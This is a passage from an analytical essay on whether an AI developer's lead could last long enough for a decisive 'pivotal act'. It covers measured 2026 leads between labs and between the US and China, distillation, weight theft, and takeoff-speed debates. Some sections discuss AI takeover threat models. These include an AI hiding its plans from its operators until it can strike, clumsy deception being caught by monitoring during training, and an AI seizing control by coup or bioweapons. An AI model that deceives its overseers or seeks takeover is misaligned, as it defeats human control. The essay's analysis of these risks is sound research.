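Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that speeding up research 10 to 100 times would raise the rate of leaks and successful spying only slightly, because human nature would be the same and people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still lagged by four years. Britain's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But Britain was trying to protect the technology of a whole economy for decades, while an AI project would have to keep its secrets for only a few years or months.

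He repeated the argument in the exchange with Davidson. If Chinese research ran at 100 times normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, take it apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would do the sensitive work and few or no people would know the secrets. Davidson agreed about spying but thought it spread little technology compared with selling and publishing. He also saw no reason for design to speed up more than copying if AI did both, since a copier starts with extra clues.

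Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different followers. Davidson had assumed that both sides would have capable AI, while Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superintelligence and a follower with ordinary human engineers. How quickly a follower can copy therefore depends on how good its own AI is, which depends on how much AI improves in the months by which it trails the leader.

Davidson then gave an estimate that supported Kokotajlo's side. He said that a six-month lead in the very fast takeoff of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo had co-written, would give the leader about a million times as much effective compute, meaning processing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times faster. He granted that copying could be too slow in that case.

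This gap comes from a scenario that Kokotajlo called a very unconfident guess, and neither he nor Davidson measured it. The same six months would be worth far less in a slower takeoff. Davidson also expected the follower to have roughly equal AI once the burst of software progress ended, so the follower could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap, so the leader would control more than half of the useful economy before the follower's AI caught up.

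### Diffusion against feedback

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled this contest between copying and self-reinforcement. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware. Copying narrows the quality gap. The leader can widen it again because better AI encourages wider adoption, which produces data and experience that improve the AI.

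When hardware is plentiful and neither gap feeds on itself directly, the lead compounds if

learning from use × extra use from better AI > fading of the quality gap × fading of the usage gap.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would fade by 20% a year if left alone, so the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both feedbacks are 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. If both feedbacks were 0.1, the left side would be only 0.01 and the follower would catch up. A lead can therefore compound even while technology keeps leaking and no AI is improving itself.

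Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower tended to catch up in only about 20% of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. In 96% of all the runs that reached this hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up its own improvement.

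These percentages are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are. Sytsma drew the number that governs the quality gap uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value makes the gap self-reinforcing. More than 60% of the simulations therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. Sytsma also had no historical data on the strength of the two feedbacks and presents the results as a guide to mechanisms rather than a forecast. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure, above all whether the leader's AI speeds up its research faster than knowledge reaches its rivals.

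### Compute, theft and distillation

Kokotajlo's model treats ideas as the only thing a project needs, but AI research also needs chips. A project can keep a large share of the world's computing power more easily than it can keep a secret, because rivals can't copy a chip by reading about it. That compute also lets the project run more experiments and more AI researchers, which raises its share of new discoveries. Davidson suggests that a company with a temporary lead could make it last by buying most of the available compute, since the company would attract more investment and might get more value from each chip.

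A leader with little compute is in a weaker position. Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's compute, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

A rival can end a lead suddenly by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because it then has the finished system without paying to develop it. It still needs chips to run the system, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies. It may also struggle to build a successor if it hasn't stolen the methods used to develop the model.

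Spies can supply some of those methods. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that they may be able to pass on engineering details and even tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, though these are harder to transfer. How much this helps depends partly on the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI improves mainly through more computation and data. If it is true, the thief's main problem is getting enough chips, but if it is false, a stolen insight may be worth more.

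A rival may be able to benefit from a leader's model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which it can buy access to like any other customer. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill uses this kind of access to question whether self-improving AI would secure anyone's lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

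Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep its best models for its own use and sell weaker ones, or limit how much outsiders can use them. One pointed out that the problem already exists, since OpenAI claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on its outputs. OpenAI also hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors cannot use it as training data. These measures slow distillation but don't protect against theft of the weights.

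Withholding a model also costs money. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could survive without sales for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. His example was DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, using public research while publishing less of their own. Competitors and governments would probably notice, and they might sabotage or seize the leading project, ending the lead it went quiet to protect.

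## How large are the leads between AI developers in 2026?

The leading AI companies still sell most of their best models, so outsiders can run the same tests on rival models and estimate how far apart the developers are. Researchers measure the gaps between the leading companies, between closed models and those anyone can download, and between the United States and China.

Many of the estimates come from the research organization Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. The original GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-point gap equals about 26 days of progress.

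### The leading companies

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

But companies often replace their own models. OpenAI held first place for seven months in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, though none of them led for much more than two months. The time another company needed to match a model better approximates the clock-time lead. Epoch's scores and release dates give the following matching times for some of the models that led the index.

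| Leading model | First match from another company | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | about 20 |
| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
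| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

After GPT-4, the intervals range from about three weeks to three and a half months, with a median of twelve weeks. The median is longer than the seven weeks a typical model stays on top, but only a quarter of GPT-4's lead.

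The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with gaps this small. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, equivalent to about a week, but GPT-5.5 Pro's score had an uncertainty range of 158 to 170. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data to May 2026 and 161.3 in the data to June, a rise equal to about seven weeks of progress. In the May data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead when it came out in February, but in the June data it never led.

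### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023.

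Edwards and Emberson measured the gap for each day from January 1 to May 28. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted a model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

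This rule is lenient. When the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average gap rose to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives about seven months.

The choice of rule matters because models come out at intervals and their scores rarely match exactly. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, its score of 151.4 fell between those of GPT-5 Pro (150.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.4). Gemini 3 Pro was then five months old, and GPT-5 Pro more than six. The commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one of these comparisons underestimates the lag and the other overestimates it, and prefers to compare trend lines fitted to many models.

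Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger than their estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The best closed models may also be missing from the index because their developers have not released them. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the lag was longer for most of 2025, at six to ten months.

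### The United States and China

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at a similar figure by another method. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

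chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subjects equal weight. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then compared the best American and Chinese models over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task.

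DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months, largely because DeepSeek had reported different benchmarks. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
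| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro kept up in mathematics but fell far behind on the two private benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI, which is part of the US government, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's data showed a widening gap, whereas an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The trend is therefore uncertain, but CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's long-run average of seven.

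Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic has a commercial and a policy interest in how people see the gap, because it competes with Chinese developers and argues in the paper for tighter controls on chips sold to them. But its wording is cautious, and the independent estimates support its estimate.

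Estimates from the second half of the year disagree more. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison. A week later, government testing reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse than the leading American models at cyberattacks.

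In early October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

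The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reported the November scores, suggests the gap could widen to nine months. The US government had tightened its rules on renting data centers in Asia to Chinese companies, and American developers had made distillation harder. The article also cites an Epoch estimate of a six to seven month gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the broad tests in 2026 fit a range of six to nine months, while the claims of near-parity rest on narrower comparisons.

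### Shares of computing power

The American lead is much larger in hardware than in models. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which adds to the American total.

But the 4% compares the output of two companies, and Chinese developers also train on American chips. Some companies smuggle them in, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance use them remotely in Southeast Asian data centers, which US export law does not prevent. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Under today's looser controls, the ratio should be below 11 to 1, much less than the 25 to 1 that Huawei's output suggests.

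JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also calls hardware the clearest American advantage. It adds that exposed supply chains and China's growing lead in energy limit this advantage, and that governments and companies have little incentive to disclose their progress or constraints.

No single company controls the American share. The leading AI laboratories together still did not use most of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest laboratory therefore used less than half. Only part of the world's AI compute goes to AI research, however, so a laboratory's share of research compute could be larger.

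### Public and internal leads

Benchmarks measure the models that outsiders can test, but a developer would carry out a pivotal act with the best model it had, released or not. If both developers keep their models back for a while, then

internal lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay.

If a developer is publicly three months ahead of a rival, and it holds its models back for four months before release while the rival holds its own back for one, its internal lead is six months. If both wait equally long, the internal lead is the same as the public one.

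According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it almost four months later, on April 16, 2025. Grok 4 matched o3's score 84 days after the release, or 201 days after the announcement. If the announced version of o3 was as good as the released one, and xAI released Grok 4 as soon as it was ready, OpenAI's internal lead was more than twice its public one.

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Epoch's data through June contain no score for the model, so the index did not reflect what Anthropic describes as a sudden advance. Developers with equal benchmark scores can also differ in how many copies of their models they have the chips to run.

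A measured gap can also overstate a lead, because most of these methods are backward-looking. Epoch, for example, measures how long ago the best model was as good as the follower's is now. The clock-time lead depends on the follower's future progress, which distillation, theft or its own discoveries could speed up. In April, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's gap at eight months, but in July Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a comparison of text answers, seven weeks after Opus 4.8 came out.

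AI companies disagree about how much distillation contributes. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect training data from American models, while Tom's Hardware reports that several of China's leading laboratories deny relying on the practice. Distillation can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks.

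In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can achieve with their own chips, data and talent from what they get from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The distinction also applies if a leader stops selling its best models, which would slow a follower that depends on distillation but not one that relies on its own research.

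### Measured leads and the needs of an act

The illustrative act described earlier took seven months with a system that was already trustworthy, or thirteen months with Yudkowsky's six months for alignment added. A typical lead between companies is twelve weeks, less than half of even the seven months. By Kokotajlo's calculation, twelve weeks would equal 30 industrial years only if progress were about 130 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, which is above his upper figure of 100.

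A company with a twelve-week public lead could have a seven-month internal lead if it held its models back about four months longer than its rival did. OpenAI delayed o3 for nearly that long, but this would have added nearly four months to its internal lead only if its rivals had released their own models immediately.

CAISI estimates that the United States leads China by eight months, which would be long enough for the seven-month act but not the thirteen-month one. At a speed-up of 45, eight months would equal 30 industrial years. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible with tighter controls, and most of that range would be long enough for the longer act too. But several competing companies share the lead over China, and each is usually only weeks or months ahead of the next. To use the whole eight months, the US government would have to take charge of the leading company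 at the start and keep the others from acting or selling their models abroad.

Open-weight models shorten the available time further. If they continue to trail by four to seven months, anyone might be able to download a model with the capability that made the act possible before a seven-month act was finished. Instead of a few companies, the leader would then have to stop everyone with a copy and enough chips to run it.

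## Does gradual progress remove the moment for a decisive act?

The value of a few months' lead depends on how far AI advances in those months. If AI improves only slightly each month, a rival three months behind has a system almost as capable as the leader's. Many people who reject pivotal acts expect AI to advance gradually and doubt that any developer will ever have the overwhelming advantage such an act requires.

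"Gradual" can mean continuous or slow. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the last, and slow if years pass between a modest system and a much stronger one. Progress can be both continuous and fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the points a millimeter away.

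Alexander was discussing Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. If the share rose evenly over the three years, a developer four months ahead would lead by about nine percentage points, for example 59% to 50%. If the same rise took only three months, that developer would reach 100% before its rival reached 20%.

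### What Christiano meant by a slow takeoff

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years that include it.

World output has usually grown by 3–4% a year in recent decades, which doubles it about every 20 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. Suppose growth is 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and then 100% in successive years. Output slightly more than doubles in the first four years, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, even though growth rises from 15% to 100% in five years. Bostrom would not call it slow. AI Impacts, a research project on the future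 of AI, notes that his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, and he thinks it would already bring almost as much military power and almost as fast growth as full AGI. By the time a developer had full AGI, other companies and governments would have strong AI too.

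World output is an imperfect guide to how smoothly AI develops. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything else starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.06 and grows fivefold every year. Total output in successive years is then about 100, 103, 108, 117, 150 and 303. It rises by half over the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's measure, even though the AI part grew by the same factor every year.

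Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the measure in a written exchange in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the world ended, because regulation and slow adoption hold back growth more than a lack of clever technology does. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it. If he is right, AI could become extremely capable while output stayed on trend, and anyone waiting for an economic signal would wait too long.

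### Reducing danger by increments

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It can also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively, by which he presumably means opportunities nobody has taken yet, such as profitable work that only AI can do. Each of these contributions lowers the risk without having to be decisive.

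Yudkowsky's claim that weak systems cannot stop the danger is harder to apply if AI becomes useful by degrees. Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually. He thinks that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. People could check its proposals, because in almost every field checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

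Incremental measures can end the acute risk period only if they keep pushing the danger toward zero, while stronger AI and additional developers may be pushing it up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% a year, and that ten separate measures each remove a tenth of the remaining danger. Together they cut the annual chance to about 7%, though no single measure makes much difference. But at 7% a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is only 23%. If people instead found ways to halve the danger every year, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 65%.

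Christiano also objects to the power a pivotal act requires. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's access to computers could also dictate a new world order. States would be right to see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond. He prefers ordinary political influence. He admits that a policy restricting dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

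However, he does not expect a calm transition. He thinks AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and that it could take only months. He also thinks AI systems might seize control in an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. The response to COVID-19 made him less confident that humanity would rise to the challenge. If the transition takes months, the incremental progress he describes would have to happen within those months, just as a pivotal act would.

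### Systems in between

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) traces many disagreements about AI safety to whether progress is continuous, the same crux that came up under Critch's post. Kulveit contrasts a step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On the slope, there are always systems with intermediate abilities. An AI might outperform people in some important field but still be bad at planning to kill everyone, or it might try to deceive its makers and do it badly.

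In Kulveit's example, developers keep testing a large model for deception while they train it. If its skill at deception rises continuously, it cannot go from hopeless to undetectable in one training step, so the developers see clumsy deception first. They can test alignment ideas on the model at that stage, show it to skeptics, and slow or halt training when its skill at deception starts rising faster. They may also be able to align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to keep its successors aligned.

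Kulveit thinks the idea of pivotal acts leads people to see sudden jumps everywhere, and would rather try to keep the world in a condition where no single AI can ever kill everyone. This would not guarantee a good outcome, because people could still end up powerless and unable to understand what was going on even if developers aligned each human-level system almost perfectly.

One commenter asked what use continuity would be if an AI went smoothly from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that an AI able to learn this fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, and that its developers could still stop training partway. An earlier, smaller disaster might have frightened them into setting up the necessary monitoring. The commenter actually expected this stretch to take a year or two, but thought people would waste the time and competition would rule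 out a pause. Another reader asked how developers would know when to stop if the AI pretended to have reached a plateau.

These objections do not refute Kulveit's point about intermediate systems, but someone has to study those systems and act on the results before the next ones arrive, and there will be no time for this if progress is fast enough.

### When would the leader act?

If overwhelming power came in a single jump, the leader would have an obvious moment to act, since an act that had been impossible would suddenly be possible and no rival could match it. On a smooth curve, the size of its advantage depends on the lead and on the doubling time, which is how long a measured capability takes to double. If the leader and its rival improve at the same rate,

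leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

The table applies this to a four-month lead and to two leads estimated in 2026: the twelve weeks typical between companies and the eight months CAISI found between the United States and China.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.17 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
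| 8 months | 1.6 | 4 | 256 |

Every figure in the table comes from a perfectly smooth curve. A system that scores twice as high on a test is not necessarily twice as powerful, but comparing the columns is still useful. A four-month lead is a small advantage if capability doubles every year and a huge one if it doubles every month.

At the slowest of these speeds, the rival's system is 79% as capable as the leader's. The rival could use it to look for signs of an attack, protect its computers and repair any damage. The leader would also struggle to tell whether being 1.26 times as capable was enough, since benchmarks are too imprecise and a trial run would reveal the plan.

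The leader would also be tempted to wait for a stronger system, and would face the same temptation every month as AI kept improving. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system will be twice as capable in a year, but so will its rival's, and the ratio between them will still be 1.26. Waiting helps with obstacles that stay the same, such as a hard engineering problem, but not against a rival whose AI is improving just as fast.

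If the leader stops improving its system in order to test it and prepare the act, its lead shrinks. With a one-month doubling time, its sixteenfold advantage falls to eightfold after one month and fourfold after two, and it disappears after four.

A commenter on Kulveit's post restated Yudkowsky's argument without relying on jumps in capability. AI first becomes able to kill everyone if nobody controls it, and AI and its makers can together carry out a pivotal act only at some higher level of capability. Smooth progress still passes through both levels. Suppose the act takes four times the capability that makes AI dangerous, and the leader is four months ahead. If capability doubles yearly, the leader needs two years to get from the first level to the second, but the rival's system becomes dangerous after four months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is still four months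 too late. If it doubles monthly, the leader gets there in two months and has another two in which to act before the rival's system becomes dangerous.

In a slow and continuous takeoff, one developer probably can't end the danger before others can cause it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander expects such a takeoff to offer many opportunities to influence events but no real center of control. He makes a partial exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies.

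### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky agrees that people will always be able to point to a weaker forerunner of any powerful system, but he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect. In his exchange with Christiano, he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. If k is 0.999, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after 10,000 generations each starting neutron has about 22,000 descendants in that generation. Similarly, a small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing.

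His other main example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution selected people for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small design change can combine several abilities into one that works in almost every field. An AI project might come across such a "core of generality" after years of steady progress on narrower tasks.

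He adds that weaker systems might have little visible effect even if they existed. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans would do nothing suspicious, since it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that could hide everything might strike. A company with an AI too weak to save the world might also keep quiet, because demonstrating the AI's abilities would attract unwelcome attention. In both cases, outsiders would see a sudden change even though the ability had grown smoothly.

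Christiano answered that a system able to take off in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could take off in a month, and that predecessor would have taken off first. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence about AI because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so they would exploit general reasoning as soon as even a weak form of it helped. He later added that training strongly discourages AIs from hiding what they can do, because it rewards impressive results.

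Christiano also expected trillions of dollars of investment to leave few large improvements for one project to find by itself. Yudkowsky replied with the examples of the Wright brothers' airplane and the first atomic pile, which he described as odd prototypes at the edge of much bigger fields. Christiano did think takeoff could be abrupt if people refused for a long time to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds.

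A small, continuous change in a nuclear pile can have an abrupt effect, so smooth inputs do not always produce smooth results. This does not show whether AI has such a threshold, or where it would be. The human brain is a closer comparison, but it is a single case and nobody designed it. A threshold would restore the moment for a decisive act, but in unfavorable conditions for a careful developer. The system that crossed it would behave least like those the developer had already tested. And if the developer had concealed its earlier systems, as Yudkowsky expects, governments would have had little reason to prepare to help.

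### A narrow edge and a point of no return

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) argues that an AI may not have to be far ahead in everything to gain a decisive advantage. It needs only enough of some offensive ability to overcome the corresponding defenses, and if attack is easier than defense, a fairly small edge in one ability could be enough. Sotala thinks writers usually assume a sudden takeoff because an AI vastly better than people at everything could obviously overcome those defenses. In his example, an AI with superior biological weapons but only moderate skill in production and logistics devastates human society, then builds its own infrastructure with factories it has bought legally.

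Sotala describes another threshold, the point at which attack overcomes defense, which even a slowly improving AI could cross. A lead that looks modest on a general benchmark could therefore be decisive if it is concentrated in the right ability.

His argument is less encouraging for anyone who wants to carry out a benign pivotal act. He points out that an AI's values affect how capable it has to be to take over. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi can use the most destructive method available, provided it can keep its power supply running afterwards. One that cares about the people now alive has to find a gentler method, which may require more sophisticated abilities. So even if capabilities grow smoothly, a reckless actor may be able to take over the world before a careful one can safely stop it, as with Pimpale's terrorists and democracies.

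Kokotajlo doubts that world output is the right thing to watch. He looks instead for points of no return, after which people can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. He argues that such a point could come well before or well after economic growth speeds up. He thinks it will probably come before, and that most of the danger lies in the cases where it does.

AI development can reach a point of no return without a jump in what AI can do. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model slightly better than its last one, and the improvement is just enough to make the model dangerous. Capability has risen smoothly, but nobody can recall the copies. An AI quietly gaining control of the company developing it could also be a point of no return, even while the economy looked normal.

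This changes the deadline for both strategies. A pivotal act has to happen before the point of no return, and so do enough of the steps in a pivotal process. Kokotajlo's idea is harder to use than Christiano's measure, because statisticians can measure output but people may recognize a point of no return only in hindsight. It is still closer to what a strategist needs to know, because the world could lose its last chance to act in the first year of a four-year doubling of output.

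### What only slowness rules out

Continuity rules out a leap from ordinary to overwhelming AI. If rivals are on the same curve, it also keeps a developer from pulling far ahead in a single step. But it does not rule out a sixteenfold advantage after four months, or a small improvement that lets attack overcome defense.

Only slow progress keeps short leads from producing large advantages and laws from falling far behind the technology. Suppose a government needs 18 months to turn evidence about an AI system into a law it can enforce. If capability doubles every year, the best systems will be 2.8 times as capable when the law takes effect as when the government gathered its evidence. If it doubles every four months, they will be about 23 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, about 260,000 times. The government could write a law with enough margin for a 2.8-fold increase, but after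 a 260,000-fold increase the law would cover systems that none of the evidence described.

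## How fast and how smoothly has AI advanced since 2023?

Most estimates put AI's recent doubling time between three and seven months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

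### METR's task horizon

METR's test set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays specialists to do many of them against the clock, and estimates the length of the rest. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, that length is only about 70 minutes. A developer planning an irreversible act would want much better odds than 80%, but METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

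*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows some of the results, with METR's 95% intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Interval in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
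| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days in the data since 2023, and every 89 days in the data since 2024. Horizons grow about sevenfold in a year at the 131-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate. The typical twelve-week lead between companies therefore corresponds to a horizon 1.6 times as long at the slower rate and 1.9 times as long at the faster one. For the eight-month American lead over China, the factors are 3.6 and 6.7.

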